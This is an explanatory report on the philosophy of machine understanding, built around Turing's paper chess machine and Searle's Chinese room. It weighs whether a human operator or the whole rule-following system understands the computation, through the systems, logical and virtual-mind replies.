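# Whether a person can understand the computation they carry out without the system understanding it

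## What does it mean to carry out a computation, and to understand it?

A computation is a procedure that turns symbols into other symbols by fixed rules. An electronic computer can carry one out, and so can a person with a pencil, who will get the same results whether or not they know what the symbols mean. When a person works through a program by hand and produces sensible answers, philosophers disagree about whether the person understands those answers, the whole system of person, rules and paper does, both do, or neither does.

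### The paper machine

In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Alan Turing used the term "paper machine" for a set of written rules together with a man who carries them out. Łupkowski (2019), in *Turing's 1948 'Paper Chess Machine' Test*, quotes Turing's central claim that a man with pencil and paper, "subject to strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine", meaning a machine that can run any program. Turing's example was chess. No computer could yet play it, so he and the economist David Champernowne wrote rules for choosing a move and followed them by hand.

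Suppose someone who has never heard of chess sits alone in a closed room with such a set of rules. Slips of paper with marks on them come in under the door. The person looks up the marks, does the arithmetic the rules call for, writes "N-KB3" on another slip and pushes it out. To the people outside, that is a reasonable chess move (knight to the third square of the king's bishop's file). The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, which raises the question of who, if anyone, is playing chess. The person in the room is the *operator*. The finite set of rules is the *program*, or the *rulebook* when it is a book. The operator, the program, the stored data and the working paper together are the *system*.

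Turing's own operator needed to know some chess. The rules in his 1953 essay *Chess* mention castling, checkmate and defended pieces, so anyone who applies them as written must already know how the pieces move. They could be rewritten for an operator who knows nothing about chess, as instructions about marks on a grid, but this would be tedious. In his 1948 report, Turing recommended an operator who was both a mathematician and a chess player, for the sake of speed. The report describes an experiment in which a poor player exchanges moves with an opponent in another room. The opponent is either a second poor player or the paper machine, meaning the operator following written rules, and the first player has to say which. Turing added that he had done a similar experiment.

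The idea of a computation allows for an operator who doesn't understand it. Logicians call a procedure for computing something an "effective method", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for one. It consists of a finite number of exact instructions; it produces the result in a finite number of steps if carried out without error; a human being can carry it out, at least in principle, with no machinery except paper and pencil; and it demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that person. Because of the last condition, the method has to work equally well whether or not the operator understands what is going on. Before electronic computers, many thousands of people did such work for a living, with the job title "computer".

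In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), the American philosopher John Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese and can tell the characters apart only by their shapes. People outside hand him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with English rules for matching it to the first, then a third with more English rules that tell him which Chinese characters to hand back. Unknown to him, they call the first batch a "script" (background information about restaurants, say), the second a "story", the third "questions", what he hands back "answers", and the English rules "the program". The stories are like those that Roger Schank's group at Yale was then giving to computers. In one, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The question is whether he ate it. After some practice, Searle's answers are as good as a native speaker's.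 Searle used this thought experiment, known as the Chinese room, to argue that no computer understands language merely by running a program.

### Three things a person might understand

"Understanding the computation" could mean several things, and a single move of Turing's program is enough to pull them apart. The program first compares material. A pawn counts 1, a knight 3, a bishop 3½, a rook 5 and a queen 10, and the operator divides White's total by Black's after following up the likely captures. Where moves tie on material, a "position-play value" decides. It rewards mobile pieces, by the square root of the number of squares they can reach, and penalises an exposed king. At the start of the game no captures are in prospect, so position-play settles the matter. Here is the sum for advancing the king's pawn by two squares (P-K4) or by one (P-K3), with square roots to one decimal place,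 as Turing took them:

| Change in position-play value | P-K4 | P-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Queen can reach 4 squares, up from 0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Bishop can reach 5 squares, up from 0 | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| Knight can reach 3 squares, up from 2 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| King can reach 1 square, up from 0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| King's exposure (a queen in its place could reach 2 squares, or 1) | −1.4 | −1.0 |
| Ranks the pawn has advanced | +0.4 | +0.2 |
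| Pawn loses the protection of a piece | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Total | 4.2 | 4.4 |

Someone can understand each step of this computation and nothing else about it. The operator in the closed room knows how to count squares on a grid, look up a square root and see that 4.4 is larger than 4.2. He can check his work and find mistakes. He doesn't know why anyone would want these calculations, or that they relate to a game.

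A different thing to understand is *how and why the procedure works*. Why, for instance, does the program divide White's material by Black's instead of subtracting? Suppose White has 10 points and Black 8. If each side loses a rook, the totals fall to 5 and 3. The difference is still 2, but the ratio has risen from 1.25 to about 1.67, so the program will favour even trades when it is ahead, which is what Turing wanted. The look-ahead has a similar rationale. The operator scores the positions at the end of each line of play, assumes that Black will pick the reply with the lowest score, and works backwards to the move that leaves White best off. A theorist of games who had never met chess could follow an outline of that method and explain why it makes sense in any two-player contest of the sort. Hand her the rulebook in Turing's notation, and she could not carry out a line of it. (The separation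 is less clean here than elsewhere. The reason a queen counts 10 and a knight 3 lies in chess itself, so what she grasps is the general method and only part of this program.)

The *subject matter* is what the symbols are about, such as chess in Turing's program or restaurants and hamburgers in Searle's room. Alick Glennie, a colleague of Turing's, played against the paper machine in Manchester in 1952 and won. Turing described him as "a weak player who did not know the system". Glennie knew what a check was and when a piece was in danger, but he could not have performed a step of the program or said how it arrived at its moves.

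Turing himself had all three, and it made him a worse operator. By the table above, his program should open with P-K3, but he played P-K4 and marked it as the move with the highest value. *Reconstructing Turing's "paper machine"* (Kasparov and Friedel, 2017) describes how, half a century later, programmers at the chess software company ChessBase turned the rules into a working program and found that it departed from the recorded game in ten places. They suspected a bug, but Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, wrote his own version and got most of the same departures. The programmer, Mathias Feist, concluded that Turing had never worked out the value of P-K3, because as a chess player he could see that it was the less logical move and rejected it. The N-KB3 that Turing wrote down at move four is also a departure, since the reconstructed program takes a pawn there. Fatigue and slips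 probably account for some of the others, as each move took him a quarter of an hour or more. But a patient operator who knew nothing about chess would have got at least the first move right.

### Systems and targets

So any claim about understanding has to say what is understood and who or what understands it. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) treats understanding as a relation between a system S and a target T, and puts every question in the form "Does S understand T?" S can be a person, a trained AI model or something larger. The paper distinguishes a person who has the use of some resource, such as a graduate with pencil and paper, from the person and the resource taken as one unit. It calls such a unit a distributed system, and the understanding need not lie in any one part of it. One of the paper's examples is whether the scientific community understands consciousness.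 In these terms, the operator of a paper machine is a person with the use of a resource, and the system, as defined above, is a distributed system that includes the operator.

What the relation consists in is a further matter. The framework has two core accounts and two requirements that one can add to either:

- On a model-based account, S understands T if it has the right things inside it, such as representations of T or suitable algorithms.
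- On an ability-based account, understanding T consists in performing well where T is concerned.
- A requirement about causal history says that the model or ability must have come about through the right sort of connection with T.
- A requirement about experience says that S must have certain feelings or subjective experiences.

Chen and colleagues do not choose among these, and the paper chess machine shows how much the choice matters. The system understands chess a little if we judge by ability. It beat Champernowne's wife, who was a beginner, and lost to Glennie. In 2012 the reconstructed program, on a shallow setting, lost to the former world champion Garry Kasparov in 16 moves, according to ChessBase's *Alan Turing plays Garry Kasparov at chess 58 years after his death*. If we judge by what the system contains, it has piece values and a tree of possible continuations, which one might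 call a crude model of the game. Its causal history also seems to count in its favor, since Turing drew the rules from introspection about how he played and called the result "a caricature of my own play".

Experience is the difficult case because a paper machine, unlike an electronic computer, undoubtedly has a conscious part, the human operator. Chen and colleagues suggest that where a human is in the loop, the human's experience could play a role even if the machine has none. But an operator who doesn't understand the computation experiences counting squares and looking up roots, and it is hard to see why that should count as anyone's experience of chess.

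### Four cases

Once T is fixed, S can be the operator or the system. Each either understands T or does not, which gives four cases. In the table, T is the subject matter, chess.

| Who understands chess? | Example |
|---|---|
| Neither | An operator who has never heard of chess follows a rulebook for producing random legal moves. |
| Only the system | The same operator works through a program that plays at world-champion level. |
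| Only the operator | Turing works through his own program and sees the blunders that it leads to. |
| Both | A grandmaster works through a program that plays at world-champion level. |

The two examples with a champion program are possible only in principle. In his introduction to Turing's essay, the philosopher Jack Copeland notes that IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million possible moves a second. An operator who examined one move a minute would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of Deep Blue's search.

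The table lists possible cases, and people who disagree about understanding will exclude different ones. Anyone who thinks that following rules can never give a system understanding will exclude "only the system" and "both". Anyone who thinks that a whole understands whatever any of its parts understands will exclude "only the operator".

This report is about the third case, in which only the operator understands. Turing's notes on the game against Glennie suggest what it would look like. He called two of the machine's early pawn moves "most inappropriate", and beside a later rook move he wrote "Heads in the sand!" He also knew why the program played this way. He observed that it was defenceless against forks (moves that attack two pieces at once), and that one could improve the rules to deal with the simple ones. So he understood both the program and the game. The rulebook contains instructions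 for choosing a move but nothing about what is wrong with those instructions.

It is less certain whether this is a true instance of the third case, because Turing was part of the system and he knew chess. The case needs an operator whose knowledge makes no difference to any move. Turing would have been one if he had kept strictly to the rules, but he let his knowledge of chess influence the first move.

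## If the operator does not understand, does it follow that the system does not?

When Turing worked through his own program, he knew more about chess than the rulebook contained. At the other extreme, Searle in his room doesn't know what the Chinese symbols mean, and he infers that a computer running the same program wouldn't know either. If this inference is good, there can be no case in which only the system understands. Searle's paper appeared in *The Behavioral and Brain Sciences* with 27 commentaries, and much of the criticism since then has concerned the step from the man to the system.

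### Searle's argument in steps

As a control, the people outside the room also give Searle stories and questions in English, which he answers as any native speaker would. To a reader outside, his answers in both languages are equally good. Yet he knows that the English stories are about restaurants, while he could not even say for sure that the others are in Chinese. So his failure to understand the Chinese stories can't be due to inattention or to the subject being too hard for him. Good answers also don't guarantee that the person giving them understands them.

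In steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. By following the program, the operator gives Chinese answers as good as a native speaker's.
2. He gives equally good answers in English, and there he understands the stories and the questions.
3. He understands nothing of the Chinese stories.
4. A computer running the program has nothing relevant to understanding that the operator lacks when he follows it.
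5. So a computer running the program does not understand the stories.
6. Nothing here depends on the details of the program, so no program is enough by itself to produce understanding.

Searle expects the objection that understanding comes in degrees, and he agrees that it does. He understands French less well than English, and German less well than French. But he understands no Chinese at all, and he thinks a programmed computer likewise understands nothing.

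Step 4 is the weak point. An electronic computer has a processor, a memory and a stored program. In the room, the operator does the work of the processor, while much of the memory and the whole program are on paper. The whole room therefore corresponds to the computer, and step 3 is about only one part of it. Searle's opponents had also been unclear about what was supposed to do the understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schank attributed understanding to the computer in the title of a 1978 paper and to the program in the text.

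A better defence of step 4 comes from the journal's editor, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who had set out to refute Searle and ended up agreeing with him. In *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, Harnad (2001) starts from the view, held by those who believe computers can think, that mental states are computational states and the hardware makes no difference. If so, anything that runs the right program must have the same mental states. Normally nobody can look into another mind to check, but if running the program is enough to have those states, a person can run it and see whether they have them. Harnad calls this "Searle's Periscope", and when Searle runs the program, he finds no understanding of Chinese.

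The periscope works only if Searle is the whole of what runs the program. With the rules on paper, he isn't.

### The systems reply and the memorised program

Defenders of the systems reply grant that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but they say he is only one part of a system that, as a whole, does. The philosopher Georges Rey compares the man to a computer's central processor, which nobody expects to know Portuguese just because the computer translates it.

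Searle's first response is disbelief. He thinks only someone in the grip of an ideology could suppose that a man who doesn't understand Chinese might understand it in conjunction with "bits of paper". His second response is *internalisation*. The man could memorise the rules and the data banks, do all the calculations in his head, and work outdoors instead of in the room. Then "there isn't anything in the system that isn't in him", and he still understands no Chinese, though he may use the Chinese word for hamburger correctly without knowing which word it is.

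No human being could do this, and some critics think that the fact matters. Searle claims to know what it would be like, and he expects his readers to know too. The computer scientist Robert Damper, in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, replies that the feat is so far beyond human powers that nobody knows. Damper learned his multiplication tables by rote as a child, and the more he used them to solve problems, the more he felt that he understood multiplication. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, since a schoolchild has a teacher and knows that the tables are about numbers. (The computer scientist Hector Levesque also disputes that a man could memorise such a program and remain ignorant.)

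Even if the man remains ignorant of Chinese, a defender of the systems reply can say that his head now contains two subsystems that barely interact, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle answers that the two are not remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle".

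This answer is less secure than it looks, because Searle describes the Chinese subsystem by what the English-speaking man can tell about it. The symbols appear to that man as "squiggle squiggle", but the dispute is about whether there is more to the subsystem than he can tell.

Searle's stronger reply is to ask why anyone would believe in the Chinese subsystem at all. The only grounds he can find are that it takes in the right input, gives out the right output and has a program in between. But his control case was meant to show that two systems can both pass a behavioural test while only one of them understands, so insisting that both must understand because both pass begs the question. He adds that, on the same grounds, his stomach would understand things, because at some level of description it also processes information and runs a program. Objecting that the stomach takes in food rather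 than information doesn't help, because the Chinese isn't information to the man in the room either.

The stomach example is a fair objection to the view that every program is a mind. It is a weaker objection to a view that requires the system to give sensible answers to any question a Chinese speaker might ask. Someone could devise a code that matches a stomach's contractions to Chinese sentences, but they would have to work out the answers first to make the sentences fit the questions. With the rulebook, the people outside can ask a new question and read the reply without working out the answer themselves.

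### From the cleaner to the company

One can reject Searle's inference without claiming that the system understands anything. Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, asks only whether the conclusion follows from the premises. He notes that if a company's cleaner has never sold pyjamas to Korea, it doesn't follow that the company hasn't. Likewise, the premise that handling symbols does not enable the man to understand Chinese doesn't settle whether it enables the system to.

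Copeland distinguishes this *logical reply* from the systems reply, with which it is easily confused. The systems reply is that the system understands Chinese, and its defenders must give Searle a reason to believe that. Copeland claims only that the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that the system fails to understand it. He even agrees with Searle that Schank's program, which answered questions about hamburgers, understood nothing.

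Damper objects that a company can own or sell things because the law created it to act for people, and nothing like that is true of a room. He adds that if the systems reply claims only that the system *could* understand, then Copeland has restated it. Damper may be right about the second point, but his objection about company law seems to fail, because a single case with true premises and a false conclusion, on any subject, shows that a form of argument is invalid.

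The cleaner example can't show that understanding is like sales, which a company can make even if its cleaner makes none. A whole can have some properties only if one of its parts has them. If no part of a machine contains copper, the machine contains none. Searle can say that the man doesn't understand Chinese, that paper certainly doesn't, and that nothing else is in the room. This shows that the room doesn't understand Chinese only if understanding is more like copper than like sales, and neither side can settle that from the story.

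Searle first infers from the man's lack of understanding that the system he is part of does not understand either. Once the man internalises the system by memorising everything, it becomes part of him, so Searle needs the new principle that if a person cannot do something, no part of that person can do it. Copeland calls this the Part-Of principle, notes that Searle never argues for it, and offers a counterexample.

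In one thought experiment, AI researchers kidnap a man and imprint a program on a small area of his cortex, without harming any of his faculties. They wire that area to a keyboard and a screen. The program proves theorems in tense logic, the branch of logic that deals with past and future. When a formula is entered at the keyboard, a proof appears on the screen, and the man is baffled by it. Part of him can prove the theorems even though he can't.

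Searle might insist that the victim can now prove theorems in tense logic, even if the victim denies it. But if we disregard that denial, we should also disregard the denial of the man who has memorised the Chinese program and says he doesn't understand Chinese, and the Chinese room argument depends on believing him.

Damper calls the scenario wildly implausible, and it is. There is a tamer version in a later paper of Copeland's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Modules in a cricketer's brain solve the tensor equations that he needs in order to catch a ball, and most cricketers could not solve a tensor equation to save their lives. A better objection is that proving and solving are things one can do without understanding, so Searle could concede both examples and keep the principle for understanding alone. Copeland doubts that such a restriction would work. He points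 out that Searle is quite happy to say that his brain understands English, so Searle has no general objection to understanding in a part of a person. (In that example the whole person understands English too, which makes it less awkward for Searle than Copeland suggests.)

Shaffer (2009), a critic of Searle's Chinese Room argument, supports Searle's charge that the systems reply begs the question. *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room* considers two forms of the reply, one claiming that the man knows Chinese in some sense and the other that the room knows it although he doesn't. The only ground for either claim is that the formal operations match those of a native speaker, but the dispute is about whether matching operations are enough.

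Shaffer argues that Searle cannot simply assert that running a program is not enough for understanding. The Chinese room story establishes that the operator lacks the mental states of a Chinese speaker. To reach a conclusion about programs in general, Searle also needs the premise that if the operator lacks those states, manipulating symbols is not sufficient for having them. Shaffer sees no reason to accept this premise. There could be an extra law of nature by which meaning emerges from any sufficiently rich system of symbols, much as liquidity emerges from large numbers of molecules. Nothing in Searle's story rules out such a law, and for all anyone knows it holds in the actual world. A critic can therefore reject Searle's conclusion without claiming that the room understands.

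In Shaffer's world, producing meaning takes both symbol manipulation and a law of nature, so Searle can still say that symbol manipulation by itself is insufficient. But then he has given no reason to think that computers in our world lack understanding, since our laws of nature might include such a law.

### One program, two sets of memories

Internalisation challenges the claim that the whole system understands, because the man seems to have become the whole system. Defenders of the *virtual mind reply* avoid this difficulty by claiming that running a program may create a further mind, distinct from both the operator and the physical system, much as a games console running a game creates a character with traits the console doesn't have. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky and others suggested this as soon as Searle's paper appeared, and the philosopher David Cole has developed it in the most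 detail.

Cole first notes that Searle says little about the conversation. Schank's programs answered a few questions about what other people did in restaurants. A program that could pass for a Chinese speaker would also have to answer questions like "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" Searle would contribute only the work of producing the answers. They would not be his own answers, because they would not depend on his height, beliefs or memories.

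Next, Cole supposes that a single program answers questions in Chinese and in Korean. The Chinese answers fit one life story and the Korean answers another. Asked in Korean whether it understands Chinese, the system replies that it doesn't. Rapaport (1990), in *Computer Processes and Virtual Persons*, lays out what Cole infers from this. Let C be the mind behind the Chinese answers, K the mind behind the Korean ones, and S Searle, the operator:

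1. C ≠ K, because they have conflicting memories and beliefs.
2. C = S if and only if K = S, because Searle stands in the same relation to both.
3. If C = S and K = S, then C = K, which contradicts line 1.
4. Therefore C ≠ S and K ≠ S.

Cole makes the same point by imagining a change of operator. If Searle lost his job halfway through and someone else took over, the Chinese conversation would go on as before. So if there is a mind that understands Chinese, it isn't Searle's, and asking him whether he understands can't tell us whether that mind does. This is still true if he memorises the program, a case that Cole and the philosopher Ned Block compare to multiple personality. The Chinese mind can't be the whole system either, because a system that also produced a Korean-speaking mind would have to both know Korean and not know it.

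The argument is valid, but line 1 assumes that C and K exist. A novelist might answer readers' letters in the names of two of her characters, who remember different childhoods. The characters are distinct from each other and from her, but nobody would think that three minds were answering the letters. Cole needs only a conditional claim, though, which is that if running the program creates understanding, that understanding belongs to someone other than Searle. If this is true, Searle's own ignorance doesn't prove, as he thought it did, that running the program creates no understanding.

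Rapaport, a computer scientist, thinks that Cole concedes too much. He argues that implementing a mind is not the same as being identical with it, so Searle can implement two minds without their being one. Rapaport himself thinks that Searle does understand Chinese but doesn't know that he does. He compares Searle to a student who follows instructions for a Turing machine without knowing that they find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. She is computing greatest common divisors even if she has never heard of them. Rapaport is surely right about the student, but it takes a further argument to show that people can understand something without knowing it, as they can compute something without knowing it. He has separate arguments that understanding can consist in symbol manipulation, which Searle would reject. By the end of the paper, he wonders whether it might be better to say only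 that adding, or understanding, is going on.

The main objection to virtual minds is that there is no reason to believe in them apart from a wish to save the theory. Harnad dismisses the idea that a man who memorised many meaningless symbols would acquire a second conscious mind that he didn't know about. He calls such suggestions "heroics" and says that similar speculations could save even creationism. He concedes that they show the Chinese room argument is not a proof, but he still considers it "the only plausible prediction based on what we know".

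How much this damages Cole's position depends on what one already believed. Someone who already has grounds for thinking that the right computation is sufficient for a mind should expect a second mind in Searle's head. For someone without such grounds, positing a second mind is an ad hoc way to save Cole's position. Harnad also concedes that the periscope detects only conscious states, which leaves Searle with no defence against someone willing to talk about unconscious understanding. Harnad thinks this would be a misuse of the word "understanding". A person may dial a phone number they can't consciously recall, but exchanging letters with a pen-pal for a lifetime in that way would be more like sleepwalking than like knowing a language.

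The physicist Roger Penrose objects along similar lines. He enlarges the room to the size of India, fills it with people doing the processing, and finds it very implausible that "some kind of disembodied 'understanding'" should accompany carrying out the steps without affecting the consciousness of the person who does so. Cole's thought experiment challenges the assumption that the person's consciousness would be affected. He imagines that each neuron in his head is conscious and fully aware of what it does, including being doused with neurotransmitters and squirting them at its neighbours. The neurons would find it hard to believe that their joint activity produced someone who understood English, even though it produces Cole, who does.

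Another reply denies that Searle runs the program at all. In Hayes, Harnad and colleagues (1992), *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind*, the computer scientist Patrick Hayes argues that a real implementation has to be mindless and mechanical, and that only then can it give rise to a mind at the virtual level. Block replies that he sees no reason why a mindful implementation wouldn't be a real one. If Hayes is right, Searle's failure to understand Chinese would show nothing about whether a computer running the program understands it. But his proposal has the odd consequence that a program might understand Chinese on a machine and stop understanding it when a person took over the same steps, even if all the answers stayed the same.

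### Stadiums, nations and a robot among the neurons

Penrose's India is one of several cases in which many people share the operator's work. The earliest is "The Game", a story that Anatoly Mickevich published as A. Dneprov in 1961, nearly twenty years before Searle's paper. In the story, 1,400 mathematics students spend four hours in a stadium, each receiving binary numbers from a neighbour, doing a small calculation and passing on the result. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The protagonist concludes, as Searle later did, that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking.

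In Block's 1978 version, every citizen of China has a telephone and a list of numbers. When the phone rings, the citizen calls the people on the list, who call the people on theirs. Nobody speaks, because only the pattern of calls matters, and it matches the pattern of neurons firing in a person in pain. Block asked whether the population could collectively be in pain while no individual felt any. He was arguing against functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, regardless of what it is made of.

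In 1990, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland argued that Searle's room was too unlike a brain. They proposed a great many operators working in parallel, each doing a tiny share of the job and none understanding the whole. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle accepted the change and moved the scene to a gymnasium full of people who speak only English. He says it is still obvious that none of them understands Chinese and that the group as a whole doesn't either.

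With so many operators, no one person contains the system, so the internalisation reply is available only if the case is changed back to a single operator. What each participant knows is also weaker evidence about what the system understands. A student who has spent four hours adding binary digits would have no idea that she was helping to translate Portuguese, whatever the stadium as a whole understood. Copeland therefore finds the fallacy even more glaring in the gymnasium than in the room. Yet many people feel *more* certain that a stadium understands nothing than that a room doesn't. This may be partly because the task is so small. One can decline to credit the students with understanding for translating a single sentence and still be unsure about Block's nation, which copies a brain neuron by neuron.

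The same reasoning would also rule out understanding in human brains. Suppose a robot philosopher wants to prove that people can't understand COBOL, an old programming language. It has a vast room of human neurons that do nothing by themselves. The robot deletes its own knowledge of COBOL, then follows instructions in another language, Java, for moving ions and neurotransmitters to wherever they would go in a working brain. The neurons now do everything that a human COBOL programmer's brain does. But the robot doesn't understand COBOL, and neither do inert neurons, so the robot doesn't see how the two together could. It concludes that humans only appear to understand COBOL.

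Since some people do understand COBOL, the robot has made a mistake. Searle would presumably say that the robot has overlooked the biology, because he holds that brains have causal powers that produce understanding and that paper lacks them. That position is consistent, but it means that the system among the neurons can understand COBOL while its operator doesn't, which the inference from the man to the system was supposed to rule out.

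For comparison, Searle imagines a man who opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, where each connection corresponds to a synapse in the brain of a Chinese speaker. When the man has turned all the right taps, a Chinese answer comes out. Searle denies that the man or the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes reproduce only the formal structure of the neurons' firing. The man and the robot among the neurons are equally ignorant, so if there is understanding in the robot's room and none in the pipes, the difference is due to the material and not to what the operator knows.

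### How much the operator's ignorance is worth

Suppose that the room has two slots, one for Chinese and one for English. The blogger Zinbiel, in *Searle's Inside Man*, imagines posting the question "Do you know what we've been discussing?" through each of them. Out of the English slot comes a puzzled note from the operator, who had suspected some sort of language program. Out of the Chinese slot comes "Of course I know." To write his note, the operator consulted his own brain and never opened the rulebook. He was reporting on himself, and Searle takes the report as a verdict on something else. Zinbiel compares the operator's view of the conversation to watching a film one pixel at a time. (The Chinese answer is not much use either. A program could print those words whatever else it did or failed to do.)

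A report is evidence against a hypothesis only to the extent that it would be less likely if the hypothesis were true. Suppose an observer starts out 50% confident that the system in the room understands Chinese. The operator is certain to say that he understands nothing if the system doesn't understand, and perhaps 99% likely to say so if it does, since all he does is look up shapes. On hearing him say it, the observer should lower their confidence from 50% to 49.7%.

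The case in which the man memorises the program may be a better test. If Harnad is right, understanding that arose in the man's own head ought to show up in his consciousness. Suppose there is a one-half chance that it would. An observer who starts out 50% confident that the system understands should then drop to 33% when the man reports that he understands nothing. Harnad would put the chance much higher than one half, which would lower the observer's confidence further, while Cole would put it close to zero, which would leave that confidence almost unchanged. How strongly the man's report counts as evidence therefore depends on a prior view about how a mind would be related to the person who runs it, and he can't arrive at that view by looking inward.

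The operator's ignorance is not evidence that the system understands, either, because an operator would be just as baffled by a rulebook that produced nonsense. But he can refute the cruder claim that *whoever* runs the right program thereby comes to understand what it is about. If Searle could memorise the program and still not know the word for hamburger, that claim is false, whether or not anything else in his head knows the word.

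## If the operator does understand, must the system understand too?

Searle's argument needs an operator who knows no Chinese. Suppose he goes home and a native speaker takes over. The people outside keep sending in stories and questions about restaurants, and good answers keep coming out. The new operator understands Chinese, but whether the room also does depends partly on what she does with the rulebook.

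### Three ways of doing the job

An operator who understands Chinese could answer questions without opening the rulebook. We can call an operator who does this the *improviser*. When someone asks whether the man in the story ate his burned hamburger, the improviser writes in Chinese that he didn't.

An *obedient* operator reads the same story and could have given the same answer, but she follows the rulebook, as Searle did. She is like a call-centre worker who knows what is wrong with the caller's router but has to read from a script.

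One way to tell whether an operator's understanding affects the answers is to replace her with someone equally careful who knows no Chinese and leave everything else alone. If the improviser's replacement also leaves the rulebook shut, the answers stop. If the obedient operator's replacement follows the rules as she did, the answers stay the same, because the rules determine every character. Her knowledge of Chinese makes no difference to them, so the system understands as much or as little as it did when Searle was at the desk. She will report that she understands every word, but she would report this whether or not the system understood anything, so an observer who was 50% confident that the system understands should stay at 50%.

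An operator who is fluent in Chinese needs discipline to keep her knowledge from affecting the output. She will notice when she has miscopied a character, because the sentence no longer makes sense, and if she goes back to correct it, her Chinese has improved the output. Turing had the same trouble keeping his knowledge of chess out of the game when he carried out his chess program by hand. Whoever wrote the rulebook could prevent this by replacing the characters with code numbers, so that she couldn't read along. Nobody would then think that her Chinese made the system understand. Yet the decoded answers would be the same as before, which suggests that her reading along had not made the system understand either.

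Most of Searle's critics would accept this, since they think the operator's state of mind is irrelevant. Restrepo (2012), in *Computers, Persons, and the Chinese Room*, describes that view as a virtual consensus and argues against it. He holds that the mental properties of the man in the room are what matter. If so, replacing Searle with a Chinese speaker might well change whether the system understands. But then the same program would produce understanding only when she ran it, so the program alone could not explain the understanding.

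In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Levesque imagines a translator who starts out knowing no Chinese but has a book that tells him to translate the message into English, think of a reply, translate the reply into Chinese and hand it back. The rest of the book is an elaborate manual with pictures of characters, vocabulary, grammar and examples of usage. A small manual might lead to the stilted Chinese of a first-time tourist, while a large one ought to lead to fairly natural Chinese.

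Levesque sorts such books by what happens to a person who memorises them. A Type 1 book, the kind Searle wants readers to imagine, leaves the person as ignorant of Chinese as before. A Type 2 book teaches the person Chinese. The translation manual is Type 2, so Searle can't assume that every book that yields good Chinese would leave him ignorant of the language if he memorised it.

The translator relies heavily on what he already understands. Someone who could use the manual but had no idea what people do in restaurants could translate the question into English but get no further. At the start, though, the translator understands English and restaurants but not Chinese, so he needs the manual to make sense of a Chinese question. Together, he and the manual seem to form a system that understands something its operator doesn't, at least until he has learned the manual by heart. This isn't mysterious,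 because the manual connects each character to a word whose meaning he already knows. For that reason, Levesque thinks supporters of AI can take no comfort from the case. The manual teaches Chinese as a second language to a reader who knows what "dog" means, but AI would need a book that taught Chinese as a first language.

### From the passenger to the bus

A system can contain a Chinese speaker without understanding Chinese. For example, nobody thinks that a bus carrying a Chinese speaker understands Chinese.

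One might object that the operator is part of the system, whereas a passenger isn't part of a bus. The driver is a closer comparison, since the bus doesn't run without her. She may speak fluent Chinese, and the bus still doesn't understand it. But her knowledge of the route determines where the bus goes, so it would be loose but not absurd to say that the bus knows its way to the station.

The operator inside the room can also understand when the system does not, if the rulebook is bad enough. Levesque mentions a speaker who only ever says "I love the Yankees!" Suppose that the rulebook's only instruction is to answer every message with that sentence in Chinese. An operator who knows Chinese understands all the questions about hamburgers but sends out the same reply each time. She is as much a part of this system as Searle was of his, but it would be perverse to say that the system understands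 the questions.

A whole seems to understand what one of its parts understands, if it ever does, only when the part's understanding produces the whole's behavior. The operator who improvises meets this condition, but the one who only follows the rules does not.

van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, take the opposing view that we would grant that the system understands Chinese if the human in it does. They describe a human who produces answers from knowledge of Chinese, beliefs about the desired output and an intention to communicate, and who does *not* draw on predefined rules. This is the improviser, and for her their claim is plausible. They say nothing about a human who has all that knowledge and follows the rules anyway.

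They also point out that people outside, who can observe only the system's behaviour, could not tell if a full mental agent replaced a rule-follower. They conclude that understanding is something we attribute to others because it helps us predict what they will do. But if only the answers count, the system deserves the same credit whoever is at the desk, and the operator's understanding is irrelevant. Someone who opened the door could also see whether the operator was using the rulebook. Taking it away would stop the obedient operator's answers, or at least change whose answers they were, but would not affect the improviser's.

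The philosopher Margaret Boden raises a more basic doubt about inferring that a whole understands because a part does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that people understand English and see bean-sprouts, while brains do neither and are only the causal basis of a person's understanding. If she is right, a whole that understands ordinarily has parts that don't, so an operator who already understands is a poor model of how any system comes to understand.

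### Where the system ends

So far, the operator has counted as part of the system. She can be included either as a component, like the driver of the bus, or as the owner of everything else in the room, and the two give different results.

The literary scholar Katherine Hayles treats the system as belonging to the operator. In the National Humanities Center's *Distributing/Disturbing the Chinese Room* (2009), she draws on the philosopher Andy Clark, who counts some of the tools that people think with as parts of their minds. Hayles argues that if everything in the room belongs to the operator's extended cognitive system, one can say that the room "knows" Chinese, at least in a behavioural sense. That qualification is unnecessary if the operator is a native speaker, because the system is then a Chinese speaker and her equipment, and she still understands Chinese while using the rulebook.

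Hayles's conclusion that the room knows Chinese relies on a very undemanding notion of cognition. She counts the basket and the rulebook as cognizers, and even the slot in the door, because it takes in characters and lets them pass. She acknowledges that words like "know" and "understand" change their meaning on her view. Her conclusion therefore does little to settle Searle's question of whether a room whose operator doesn't understand Chinese can understand what a hamburger is.

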